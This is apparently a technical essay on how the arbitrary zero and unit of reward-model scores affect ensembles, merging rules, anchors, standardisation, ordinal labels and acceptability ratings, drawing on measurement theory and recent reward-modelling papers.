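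The two groups disagree about what such a distance should guarantee. EPIC's bound covers only the best policy for each reward, whereas Skalse and colleagues bound the worst-case regret over all pairs of policies, from above and below. They show that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because regret is always zero where actions make no difference. Both claims are correct, because STARC's lower bound depends on the particular environment. EPIC is designed not to depend on it, so that the result still applies if the environment changes. For a chatbot that gives single responses, this difference matters less than whether the sample includes the responses that training will make common.

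### Sums, minimums and penalties

An ensemble is a group of reward models used together so that one model's errors alone cannot make a response win. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, list several ways to combine the models' scores, including the mean, the worst case (the lowest score) and a penalty for uncertainty. A common measure of uncertainty is the variance of the scores.

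Suppose model A scores responses a and b to one prompt at 3 and 2, while model B scores them at 1 and 4. The table shows which response ranks higher under each of these rules, first with these scores and then after a change to one model.

| Rule | Original scores | 5 added to B's scores | A's scores multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | b, 6 to 4 | b, 11 to 9 | a, 16 to 14 |
| Minimum | b, 2 to 1 | a, 3 to 2 | b, 4 to 1 |
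| Mean minus variance | b, 2 to 1 | a, 2.25 to −6.75 | b, −2 to −41 |
| Average predicted chance of winning | b, 61% | b, 61% | a, 52% |
| Number of models in favour | Tie | Tie | Tie |

Adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change which response has the higher sum, because both sums change by the same amount. Model B scores response b 3 points higher than a, and model A scores a 1 point higher than b, so b's sum is 2 points higher. Changing A's unit reverses this ranking if it multiplies A's scores by more than 3. The mean always ranks the responses the same way as the sum, since it is the sum divided by the number of models.

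Taking the minimum compares score levels between models, and those levels depend on arbitrary offsets. Adding 5 to B's scores puts both of them above A's, so the minimum is always A's score and B has no influence. A developer who uses the lowest score for safety may therefore be following only one model on each prompt, and that model may differ between prompts.

A variance penalty has a similar weakness. Let d be B's score minus A's for a given response. The variance of the two scores is d²/4, and adding an offset k to B makes it

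(d + k)²/4 = d²/4 + dk/2 + k²/4

The last term is the same for every response, but dk/2 varies with d. Since d is −2 for a and 2 for b, an offset of 5 raises the variance from 1 to 2.25 for a and from 1 to 12.25 for b. The penalty then treats b as far more uncertain than a, although the offset does not change the models' predicted choices.

The weight of a variance penalty also depends on the unit of the scores, even when all models share one. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the penalty counts for twice as much relative to the mean. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this, but it doesn't solve the problem with offsets.

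In practice, an ensemble may consist of copies of one network trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their offsets may well be similar, which would make the minimum less arbitrary than in the table, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain them to be similar.

### Which merging rules are possible

Measurement theorists asked which formulas can combine several people's judgments long before reward models existed. In an example from Narens and Luce, two judges each rate objects on their own ratio scale, and comparing arithmetic means can give opposite answers in different units. Suppose the first judge rates x and y at 2 and 1, and the second rates them at 3 and 5. The arithmetic means are 2.5 and 3, so y is ahead. If the first judge's unit becomes ten times smaller, those ratings become 20 and 10, and x is ahead by 11.5 to 7.5. The geometric means are 2.4 and 2.2 before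 the change and 7.7 and 7.1 after it, so x is ahead both times.

The mathematician Fred Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, compares such an arithmetic mean to averaging a person's height and weight. Roberts also retells an example by Fleming and Wallace that uses real scores for three computer systems, R, M and Z, on five benchmarks. To make the benchmarks comparable, one divides each score by a chosen reference system's score on the same benchmark and then averages the results. In the table, higher scores are better.

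| System | Arithmetic mean, relative to R | Arithmetic mean, relative to M | Geometric mean, relative to R | Geometric mean, relative to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| M | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Z | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

By arithmetic mean, Z is best when R is the reference, but R is best when M is the reference. By geometric mean, the order is R, M, Z in both cases. Similarly, if a developer averages each response's odds of beating a reference response across several reward models, the winner can depend on the reference unless the average is geometric.

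János Aczél and Roberts worked out which averages are possible in *On the possible merging functions* (1989). They look for a function F that turns n scores into one combined score. The method, which goes back to Luce, requires that every admissible change to the inputs produce an admissible change in the output. Two of their results, as Roberts states them, bear on reward models:

- Suppose the inputs are positive and lie on ratio scales whose units can change independently, the output lies on a ratio scale, and F is continuous. If F also meets the conditions of agreement and symmetry, it is the geometric mean.
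- Suppose the inputs lie on interval scales with a common unit and independent zeros, and the output lies on an interval scale. If F meets the same two conditions, it is the arithmetic mean, and the proof doesn't need continuity.

Agreement means that if all the inputs equal some number, so does the output. Symmetry means that exchanging the inputs does not change the output. Without symmetry, the second result allows any weighted sum whose weights add up to 1.

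For Bradley–Terry models with the same unit, the two results lead to the same method. Strengths are on ratio scales and scores are their logarithms, so the arithmetic mean of the scores is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the strengths. In the example, the arithmetic mean scores of 2 for a and 3 for b correspond to geometric mean strengths of 7.4 and 20.1.

The agreement condition only fixes the scale of the output, and it is odd when the models' scales are independent, because "both models give 5" is then not a meaningful statement. A related theorem drops this condition and requires only that the ranking of responses stay the same when the units change. According to a review of *Determining merged relative scores*, a continuous rule for combining positive numbers gives a ranking that is unaffected by independent changes of unit only if the rule is a strictly monotonic function of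 a product of powers, s₁^c₁ · s₂^c₂ · … · sₙ^cₙ. For strengths, this means that a ranking is unaffected by independent offsets only if it follows a weighted sum of the scores. Rankings by the minimum or the variance penalty do not, so independent offsets can change them.

In the table above, adding offsets to the scores did not change the average predicted chance of winning, even though this average is nonlinear. This does not contradict the theorem, because the method compares two responses directly instead of first giving each one a combined score.

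If each model also has its own unknown unit, even the weighted sum fails, much as Sen's theorem on separate units suggested. A shared scale allows more rules. Marichal describes the case where all the inputs and the output share the same zero and unit. If the rule must also be symmetric, never decrease when an input rises, and be bisymmetric, the possible rules are the arithmetic mean, the minimum and the maximum. Bisymmetry means that combining the rows of a square table and then combining the results gives the same answer as starting with the columns. So a worst-case ensemble, which takes the minimum score, can be legitimate, but only after someone has given its members a common zero and unit.

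### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers also combine reward models that measure different qualities. Wang and colleagues, whose work on rewards that reflect the chance of a good response came up earlier, trained one model on judgments of helpfulness and another on judgments of harmlessness. Their baseline was the usual weighted sum,

R = w · r(helpful) + (1 − w) · r(harmless)

The offsets don't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, because they add the same constant to R for each response. The effect of the weight, however, depends on the units of the two scores. With w at 0.6, a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets a 1.5-point loss in harmlessness. If noisier judgments of harmlessness halved all the harmlessness scores, keeping the same trade-off would require a w of about 0.43. The claim "helpfulness counts for 60%" is therefore not meaningful unless the units are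 known.

Trying many weights largely avoids this difficulty, just as trying many values of β does for a single reward. Wang and colleagues tried every weight from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. By their measure, the best weight was 0.5 when they picked the best of several responses and 0.6 when they trained the language model by reinforcement learning. These weights would not carry over to another pair of reward models.

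A weighted sum also lets strength in one quality make up for weakness in the other. In an example from the paper, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities. Another beats it 99% of the time on one quality but only 45% of the time on the other. The log-odds add up to 4.4 in both cases, so an unweighted sum scores the two responses equally. A developer who wants every response to be both helpful and harmless would prefer the first.

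### The log-sigmoid transformation

To favour such balanced responses, Wang and colleagues transform each score before adding:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Here r_ref(x) is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and u is the reward described earlier, the logarithm of the chance that a rater prefers the response to the reference. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so if judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the chance that the response beats both references. In the example, this chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.99 × 0.45 ≈ 0.45 for the other, so the balanced response is 1.8 times as likely to beat both references.

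Subtracting the reference also removes the offsets, which cancel in r − r_ref. Wang and colleagues note that without a reference, any nonlinear transformation would be sensitive to the offsets. The merging theorem does not rule out their method because the combined score depends on more than the response's own scores.

The result now depends on the reference, though. Suppose again that model A gives a 3 and b 2, while model B gives a 1 and b 4. If the reference scores 2 under A and 1 under B, a beats it on both qualities with probability 0.37 and b does so with probability 0.48, so b is ahead. If the reference scores 3 under A and 0 under B, the probabilities are 0.37 and 0.26, so a is ahead. The result also still depends on the units. With the first reference, multiplying all of A's scores by 5 raises a's probability to 0.50 and leaves b's at 0.48. The transformation makes the comparison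 meaningful in the first two families, but not in the third.

This dependence is partly intended. A transformed score rises almost point for point with the raw score while a response is well below the reference, and hardly rises once the response is well above it. Lowering the reference for one quality therefore shifts the emphasis to the other, and Wang and colleagues use the references in place of weights. When training for harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference responses. For helpfulness alone, they aimed to set the reference at the 85th percentile of the scores of the starting model's responses to each prompt.

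They estimated that percentile rather than measuring it afresh for every prompt. They sampled 64 responses per prompt, trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and calculated the reference from the two predictions. Any error in the predicted mean acts as a new offset. This could be a serious weakness, because the simple probes that Hasanaliyev and colleagues fitted to prompts explained at most about 60% of the variance in mean scores.

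An experiment on helpfulness tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference to training, as the theory predicts. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than the raw scores. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the arbitrary offsets, which make a constant reference "fundamentally not meaningful", but they also suggest that zero may have been too high or too low for this reward model. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it is suggestive evidence that the offsets did harm.

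The sum of transformed scores did better than the best weighted sum at improving the two qualities together, both in selecting among up to 191 responses and in reinforcement learning. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median response on both qualities. This measure matches the goal of the transformation and gives no credit for a large gain in one quality with a small loss in the other. The result supports the method for developers who share that goal, but does not show that adding raw scores is wrong for those who accept such trade-offs.

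### Ensembles of AI judges

In later work on ensembles, Afrin and Shihab address scale explicitly for judges that may be reward models or language models asked to give ratings. Judges trained separately can differ in both zero and unit, so Afrin and Shihab first convert each judge's scores to a common calibrated scale by subtracting one number and dividing by another. They choose both numbers using data kept apart from training and testing. They write that replacing scores with ranks isn't enough to justify adding them. If a judge's raw scores do not have equal steps, one must instead fit an increasing function that maps them to a target shared by all the judges.

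This demand is stricter than necessary for choosing among responses to one prompt by their mean score. The second theorem of Aczél and Roberts requires a common unit but not a common zero. Afrin and Shihab's own bounds are consistent with this. The prompt offsets drop out of the bound on how much quality is lost by picking the wrong response, but remain in the bound on how far the winner's score overstates its quality.

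The calibration is too weak for measuring disagreement, however, because it subtracts one number per judge, while the judges' offsets differ from prompt to prompt. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected disagreement, defined as the variance of the judges' scores, has two parts. One comes from differences in the judges' offsets for the prompt, and the other from errors that vary between responses. A developer who interprets disagreement as uncertainty about a response needs to remove the first part.

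Even then, disagreement reveals only errors that the judges do not share. If every judge gives long answers two extra points, the judges agree perfectly, and averaging their scores leaves the error intact. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores from the judges alone cannot reveal such an error. As in the argument for offsets, adding two points to the true quality of long answers and subtracting two from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores therefore fit equally well whether long answers are really better or all the judges overrate them.

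For cases where no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues propose grouping reward models by their EPIC distance and trusting larger groups more, because several methods arrived at a similar result. This agreement is weaker evidence if the methods' mistakes are correlated than if they are independent. If the errors of five reward models have equal variance and an average correlation of 0.5, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of 1.7 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this figure above 2.

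Finding errors shared by the whole ensemble requires outside evidence, such as a separate judge whose scores stand in for true quality. Afrin and Shihab show that the judge's own random errors look exactly like a shared error. They propose using two outside judges whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, and calculating the covariance between errors measured against one judge and errors measured against the other. The judges' random errors then cancel on average. The method is most credible when the judges work differently, for example when one is a program that checks answers exactly and the other is a language model.

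## Ways to fix a zero and a unit

Fixing the zero or the unit of a reward score takes outside evidence. Many common methods only subtract one number from the scores or divide them by another. This adds no evidence, just as converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius adds no information. Other methods collect a new kind of judgment, which can rule out transformations that comparisons within prompts leave open.

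### Conventions

The table applies six conventions to the first model's scores for a and d, the best responses to prompts P and Q. The number m is the mean score of a set of demonstrations (here b and d), and μ(x) and s(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for prompt x.

| Convention | New score | a | d | Numbers unchanged in families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift for all prompts | r − m | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
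| Centring each prompt | r − μ(x) | 1.33 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| One anchor per prompt (b for P, e for Q) | r − r(anchor) | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Two references per prompt (c and b for P, e and d for Q) | (r − lower) / (upper − lower) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Standardising each prompt | (r − μ(x)) / s(x) | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1 to 4 |
| Percentile within each prompt | Share of responses scoring no higher | 100% | 100% | 1 to 5 |

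Response a is ahead in four rows, d is ahead in one, and they tie in the last. All the numbers are correct, but we can't tell from any of them whether a answers P better than d answers Q.

Shifting all scores by a single number, m, is the weakest method. A developer might choose m so that human-written demonstrations average zero. If b and d are the demonstrations, m is 1.5 in the first model and −1 in the second, and a's shifted score is also 1.5 in the first and −1 in the second. "Response a is better than the average demonstration" is therefore meaningful only if comparisons link the prompts, because one number can't remove a different offset from each prompt.

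Developers can also centre the scores during training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a paper on ensembles of reward models, adds a penalty to the usual loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and η is a small positive number. If a and b score 3 and 2, lowering both scores by 2.5 removes the penalty and leaves the gap at 1.

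The aim was to make the minimum or median of several models' scores usable. In the earlier ensemble, model A scored a and b at 3 and 2, and model B scored them at 1 and 4. The centred scores are 0.5 and −0.5 for A, and −1.5 and 1.5 for B. The minimum now favours b, and adding 5 to B's original scores no longer changes that. Multiplying A's scores by 5 still makes it favour a, because centring does not fix the unit.

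The new zero is the midpoint between the scores of whichever two responses the raters compared. Response b scores −0.5 if its rival was a, but 1 if its rival was c. Every pair averages zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible, so "b scores above zero" means only that b beat its rival.

*ToolRM* (2025) uses the penalty for reward models that judge how language models call software tools. *PerSPL* (2026), which trains reward models for individual users, found that centring alone had little effect on accuracy within pairs. But a later stage of training on unpaired data improved the results with centring and made them worse without it.

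### Scores relative to an anchor

Subtracting the score of an anchor b from the score of a response a gives the gap between them. In families 1 and 2, "response a scores 1 against b" is therefore a meaningful statement about the pair, like any other statement about a gap.

Comparing such scores between prompts needs more care because the result can depend on the anchors. With b and e as the anchors, d scores 2 and a scores 1. With c in place of b, a scores 3 and d still scores 2. Both results are correct, since a is 1 point above b and 3 points above c. But the comparisons cannot support a developer's claim that d scored higher if the claim leaves out the anchors.

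Anchors can still solve a practical problem. *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models* (2025) describes a model that scores answers about satellite and aerial images. The paper first used the raw scores as rewards, without knowing their range. Training was unstable, and the scores outweighed a second, rule-based reward. Squashing functions such as the logistic did not help, probably because the scores fell where these functions are almost flat. For example, scores of 12 and 15 both become more than 0.9999. The paper then switched to rewards measured against a reference answer. If the reference scores 12, the same two answers get 0 and 3, which the logistic function turns into 50% and 95%.

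The choice of anchor can also change a ranking of language models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) took 22 models and 750 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. They used each model in turn as the anchor, had a language model judge the other models' responses against it, and ranked the models by win rate. They compared each ranking with one from human votes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor. When they instead compared each ranking with one based on the same judge's comparisons of all possible pairs, tau ranged from 0.82 to 0.96.

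The strongest model in the set, o3, was the worst anchor on both measures. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts give almost no information about how the others compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a model of middling strength as the anchor, or no anchor when there are only two or three models to compare.

The same thing can happen even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In this example, policy 1 responds with a and e, and policy 2 with b and d. With b and e as anchors, their average win rates are 62% and 69%, so policy 2 is ahead. If Q's anchor is replaced with an answer that scores 6, both policies almost always lose on Q. The gap between their win rates then comes almost entirely from P, and policy 1 leads by 37% to 25%. The difference in mean score, however, is 0.5 in policy 2's favour whichever anchors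 are used.

Two references per prompt fix a unit as well as a zero, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this method to combine results from different benchmarks. One reference model's result becomes 0 and a stronger one's becomes 1, and other results can fall below 0 or above 1. As the project advanced, the developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models, and they warn that combined scores are directly comparable only if they use the same references. In the table, a scores 1.5 because the upper reference is b. If a were the upper reference, it would score 1 and b would score 0.67.

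### Standard deviations and percentiles

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt's responses removes the unit without reference responses. *DARC* (2026) does this to combine several reward models whose scores differ in zero and unit. For each model and prompt, it subtracts the mean of the candidate responses' scores and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. "Response a is 0.87 standard deviations above the mean of a, b and c" is meaningful in families 1 to 4.

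However, the result depends on the other candidates. Without c, a would be only 0.71 standard deviations above the mean. When a model gives two candidates different scores, the standardised scores are always 0.71 and −0.71, however large or small the gap, so adding up several models' standardised scores amounts to counting votes. With more candidates, standardising gives a model whose scores barely differ as much influence as one whose scores differ widely. Some reinforcement learning methods also train on standardised rewards. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) does this for robots by comparing each attempt with a group of others.

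Percentiles go further and keep only the order. Under a reference policy, the new score is

F(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)), where y′ is a response drawn from the reference policy

This makes "the response is at least as good as 90% of what this language model writes for this prompt" meaningful in every family, but it can't identify prompts for which all the model's responses are bad. If there are no ties, a cut-off at the 70th percentile keeps about 30% of the reference policy's responses to every prompt, however good or bad they are. Percentiles therefore remove the information that pooled selection needs. Centring can also remove it, which may be why subtracting reference means made selection worse in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments.

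### Data that narrow the possibilities

New data, unlike a convention, can show that one of two models is wrong. The next table lists what several kinds of judgment add to comparisons within prompts. In the formulas, w is a payment, h is a rating, ζ_k is the threshold for label k, and t is a standard of acceptability.

| New data | Link to the scores | Newly meaningful | Still undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
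| Comparisons between prompts | P(a over d) = σ(r(a) − r(d)) | a scores higher than d | Whether c scores above zero |
| Payments for improvements | w ≈ r(y′) − r(y) | An improvement on P is worth more than one on Q | Whether a is better than d |
| Strength labels for pairs | P(label at least k) = σ(gap − ζ_k) | How large a gap raters call "much better" | Whether a is better than d |
| Ratings of single responses | h ≈ r(x, y) | a has a higher rating than d | Whether the steps between ratings are equal |
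| Ordered labels for single responses | A probability for each label | Users are more likely to be satisfied with a than with d | How far apart the labels are |
| Judgments of acceptability | P(accept) = σ(r − t) | Raters would accept c more often than not | Whether c meets a stricter standard |

If comparisons already connect the responses within each of K prompts, then in principle K − 1 comparisons between prompts can connect them all. But each link is noisy, and the errors accumulate along a chain. If each link has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a point, the estimated difference between two prompts 100 links apart has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer therefore needs many votes per link or many short routes between prompts. Raters also need a clear question, because "which response answers its own prompt better?" could mean better relative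 to what is possible, or more useful to the person asking.

Data on willingness to pay give rewards a common unit but no common zero. Whitfill and Slocum use the data described earlier to fit a reward model by minimizing (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)². This loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards leaves it unchanged. Differences in mean reward need only a common unit, however. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough such data their method finds the best available language model, whereas no method that uses only which response won can always do so.

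Whitfill and Slocum's argument assumes that the payments measure value consistently, but raters stated amounts without spending real money. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which assumes that the strength of preferences varies by the same amount for every rater. This scaling is a convention, and it would hide a real difference if one rater saw more important errors than another.

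### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Ratings seem to solve the whole problem, because the regression loss (r(x, y) − h)² fixes levels as well as gaps. To test whether training on ratings reduces accuracy, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had raters score two responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, among other qualities, and then record which one they preferred and how strongly. After the team dropped ties and cases of strong disagreement, 6,766 pairs remained for training. The team trained the reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench.

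| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, using only which response won | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7% |
| The same weighted loss, starting from the regression model | 93.7% |

Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well once the training used the strength of preferences, and combining them worked best. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data does not matter too much. Their conclusion holds for the accuracy they measured, which concerns only responses to the same prompt, but it may not hold for pooled selection, where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got better results by training on correct mean ratings.

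The regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, and each whole number has a description, such as "mostly helpful" for 3. The best comparison-trained model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering data with an absolute cut-off, and comparison-trained models only for choosing among responses to the same prompt.

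Ratings lose detail, however. When two responses had the same rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A rating of 3 covers a range of quality, and a comparison can separate responses within that range.

### Ordered labels

A model can estimate the probability of each label and use only the labels' order in training, instead of treating them as points on a number line. *WildReward* does this with labels from real conversations. A language model sorted each user's next message into one of five classes, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. *WildReward* dropped the neutral class and numbered the others from 1 to 4, which left about 186,000 responses. The reward model learns the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, so the loss doesn't depend on how far apart the labels are.

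Equal spacing comes back in the last step, though. The final score is

R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

which is the expected label. Suppose one response has a 70% chance of label 4 and a 30% chance of label 1, while another is certain to get label 3. Their scores are 3.1 and 3, so the first is ahead. If we renumber the top label from 4 to 3.2, the order of the labels is unchanged, but the first response drops to 2.54. "The first response has the higher score" is therefore meaningless if the labels are only ordinal. "It has a 70% chance of leaving the user explicitly satisfied" doesn't depend on the numbering at all, so a developer can avoid the problem by setting the cut-off on one of the probabilities.

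*WildReward*'s predictions for pairs were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, a reward model with separate scores for several qualities. But the team first fitted a slope and a constant to half the test data, and the test then used score gaps, so it can't show that the zero is right.

The labels also measure satisfaction, which can differ from quality because users often react badly when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. The team corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. In tests where a refusal was the right response, a smaller version of the model preferred it only 28.5% of the time when trained without these corrections, compared with 90.4% with them. Without the corrections, its accuracy on harmless requests was higher, at 97% rather than 72%, so it had mainly learned to score refusals low.

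Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply ordered labels to pairs instead. Earlier methods set the size of each label by hand. One subtracted a margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the gap between the two scores, depending on the strength of the preference. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds together with the scores. If the threshold for "better" were 1.5 and the one for "much better" were 3, a gap of 2 would give a 62% chance of at least "better" and a 27% chance of "much better". Learning the thresholds can reveal unequal steps between labels, but the formula uses only gaps, so each prompt's scores still have an arbitrary offset.

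On 448 test pairs, their model predicted the exact label out of seven 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Ordinary reward models with thresholds fitted after training reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. When they shifted every training label by one level, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for the original labels. This suggests that the method tolerates raters who consistently exaggerate or understate their preferences, although RewardBench accuracy depends only on which response wins.

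One of Afsharrad and colleagues' headline results fails the invariance test. On pairs ranked wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 3.83 points for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.50 for their model, which they describe as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But the two models have different units. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that without a penalty on large thresholds, the scores and thresholds of a model that fits every label can grow forever, so the strength of the penalty helps to set the size of a point. Dividing all of the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would shrink its average gap just as much without correcting any rankings. The fall in the number of errors from 433 to 282 is meaningful, because it doesn't depend on the unit.

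A fixed range of scores does not fix a zero either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has a language model assign probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9 and trains it to give the chosen response the higher rating. Rating the chosen response 9 and the rejected one 8 satisfies this goal perfectly, but so does rating them 2 and 1. The paper therefore adds labels for single responses, which push bad responses towards 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6, and good ones towards 7 to 9.

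To test the effect, experts selected 100 good and 100 bad responses. The model trained without the extra labels already tended to score the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below, another sign that networks can learn useful levels from comparisons. With the labels, the scores moved into the intended ranges. The test included only clear cases, so it doesn't show whether a cut-off between, say, 5 and 6 would be reliable. Adding the labels lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%, but raised it from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiably correct answers. The paper suggests that the drop may be due to errors in its labels for general data, most of which came from an AI model with simple manual correction.

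### Judging whether a response is acceptable

The most direct way to give zero a meaning is to ask raters whether a response is good enough. Suppose a rater accepts a response with probability σ(r − t), and we set the standard t to 0. The first model then predicts that raters accept c 50% of the time, b 88% and a 95%. The second model, with P's scores 5 points lower, predicts that they accept c less than 1% of the time. A few dozen judgments would show which model is wrong.

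Fixing the zero makes the ratio of 3 to 2 meaningful, since a's log-odds of acceptance are 1.5 times b's. But this doesn't mean that a is 1.5 times as good, because under a stricter standard, with t at 1, the same responses would score 2 and 1, a ratio of 2.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses two standards to fix both the zero and the unit. It gives each response a mean quality r and a standard deviation s, which allows for disagreement between raters. Comparisons alone leave the zero and the unit of these numbers open, as they do whenever the noise level is unknown. But suppose we know how often a response passes a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that match these two probabilities, then

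s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Let the thresholds be 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". A response that passes them 97.7% and 84.1% of the time has z-values of 2 and 1, so s is 1 and r is 2. One that passes them 69.1% and 50% of the time has z-values of 0.5 and 0, so s is 2 and r is 1. This calculation works for each response separately, so it also removes the prompt offsets, provided that "acceptable" and "good" mean the same thing for every prompt.

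In the paper's experiments, however, a Skywork reward model or a language model scored the responses, and the thresholds were quantiles of these scores, so no person judged what was acceptable. For models trained on about 8,000 MultiPref comparisons, adding the extra labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the labels may have helped simply by passing on what a stronger model had learned. And when the labels come from a reward model trained on comparisons, whether a response is above the upper threshold depends on that model's own prompt offsets, so the new zero is no better founded than the old one.

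### Are the steps between ratings equal?

The main objection to ratings is that they are ordinal, since numbered labels do not show that the steps between them are equal. Whitfill and Slocum reject rating scales for this reason. The outputs of a regression model trained on such ratings are also ordinal, however precise they look.

The objection holds for averages but not for claims that depend only on order. If ratings are ordinal, we may apply any strictly increasing function to them, but it must be the same function for every prompt. Doing so doesn't change whether "Response a has a higher rating than d" or "b is among the top 30% of the pool" is true. The prompt offsets would make both claims meaningless. Pooled selection therefore needs only a shared order, while a claim about the average rating of the selected responses needs equal steps between ratings. A developer who doubts that the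 steps are equal can instead report the share of selected responses with a rating of at least 3.

This reply assumes that all raters use the scale in the same way. If a strict rater handles all the responses to P and a lenient one handles all the responses to Q, the difference in strictness acts like a prompt offset. Subtracting each rater's mean helps only if the raters saw equally good responses on average. It is safer to assign raters to prompts at random and have everyone rate some of the same responses, so that their strictness can be compared directly.

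Filtering can also make agreement look better than it is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.49 for raters' raw preferences, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.88 after the team kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped unclear cases. This removes outliers from the training data, but it doesn't make raters use the preference scale in the same way.

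Showing that a rating scale has equal steps requires a separate way to compare the steps. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between differences in ratings and strengths of preference, but correlation is a weak test of equal spacing. For example, the numbers 0 to 4 have a correlation of 0.96 with their squares, even though the steps between the squares are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The strengths of preference were also numbered labels. The same raters gave both judgments one after the other, so they may have tried to make them consistent.

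Choice frequencies would better test whether the steps between ratings are equal. If they are, and the Bradley–Terry formula holds, raters should prefer a response rated 1 to one rated 0 as often as they prefer a 4 to a 3, and the odds for a two-step difference should be the square of the odds for one step. Different people should do the rating and the comparing. One could also ask people whether the improvement from 0 to 1 or from 3 to 4 is larger, and check that their answers stay consistent when steps are combined. Payments and gambles test whether the steps are equal in value. A person who values them equally should be indifferent between a certain 2 and a coin flip between a 1 and a 3.

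These tests can give different results. When two responses are one point apart, raters might choose the higher-rated one 73% of the time anywhere on the scale, yet pay five times as much to improve a response from 0 to 1 as from 3 to 4, because a response rated 0 is dangerous. The steps would then be equal for predicting choices but not for deciding which responses to improve first.
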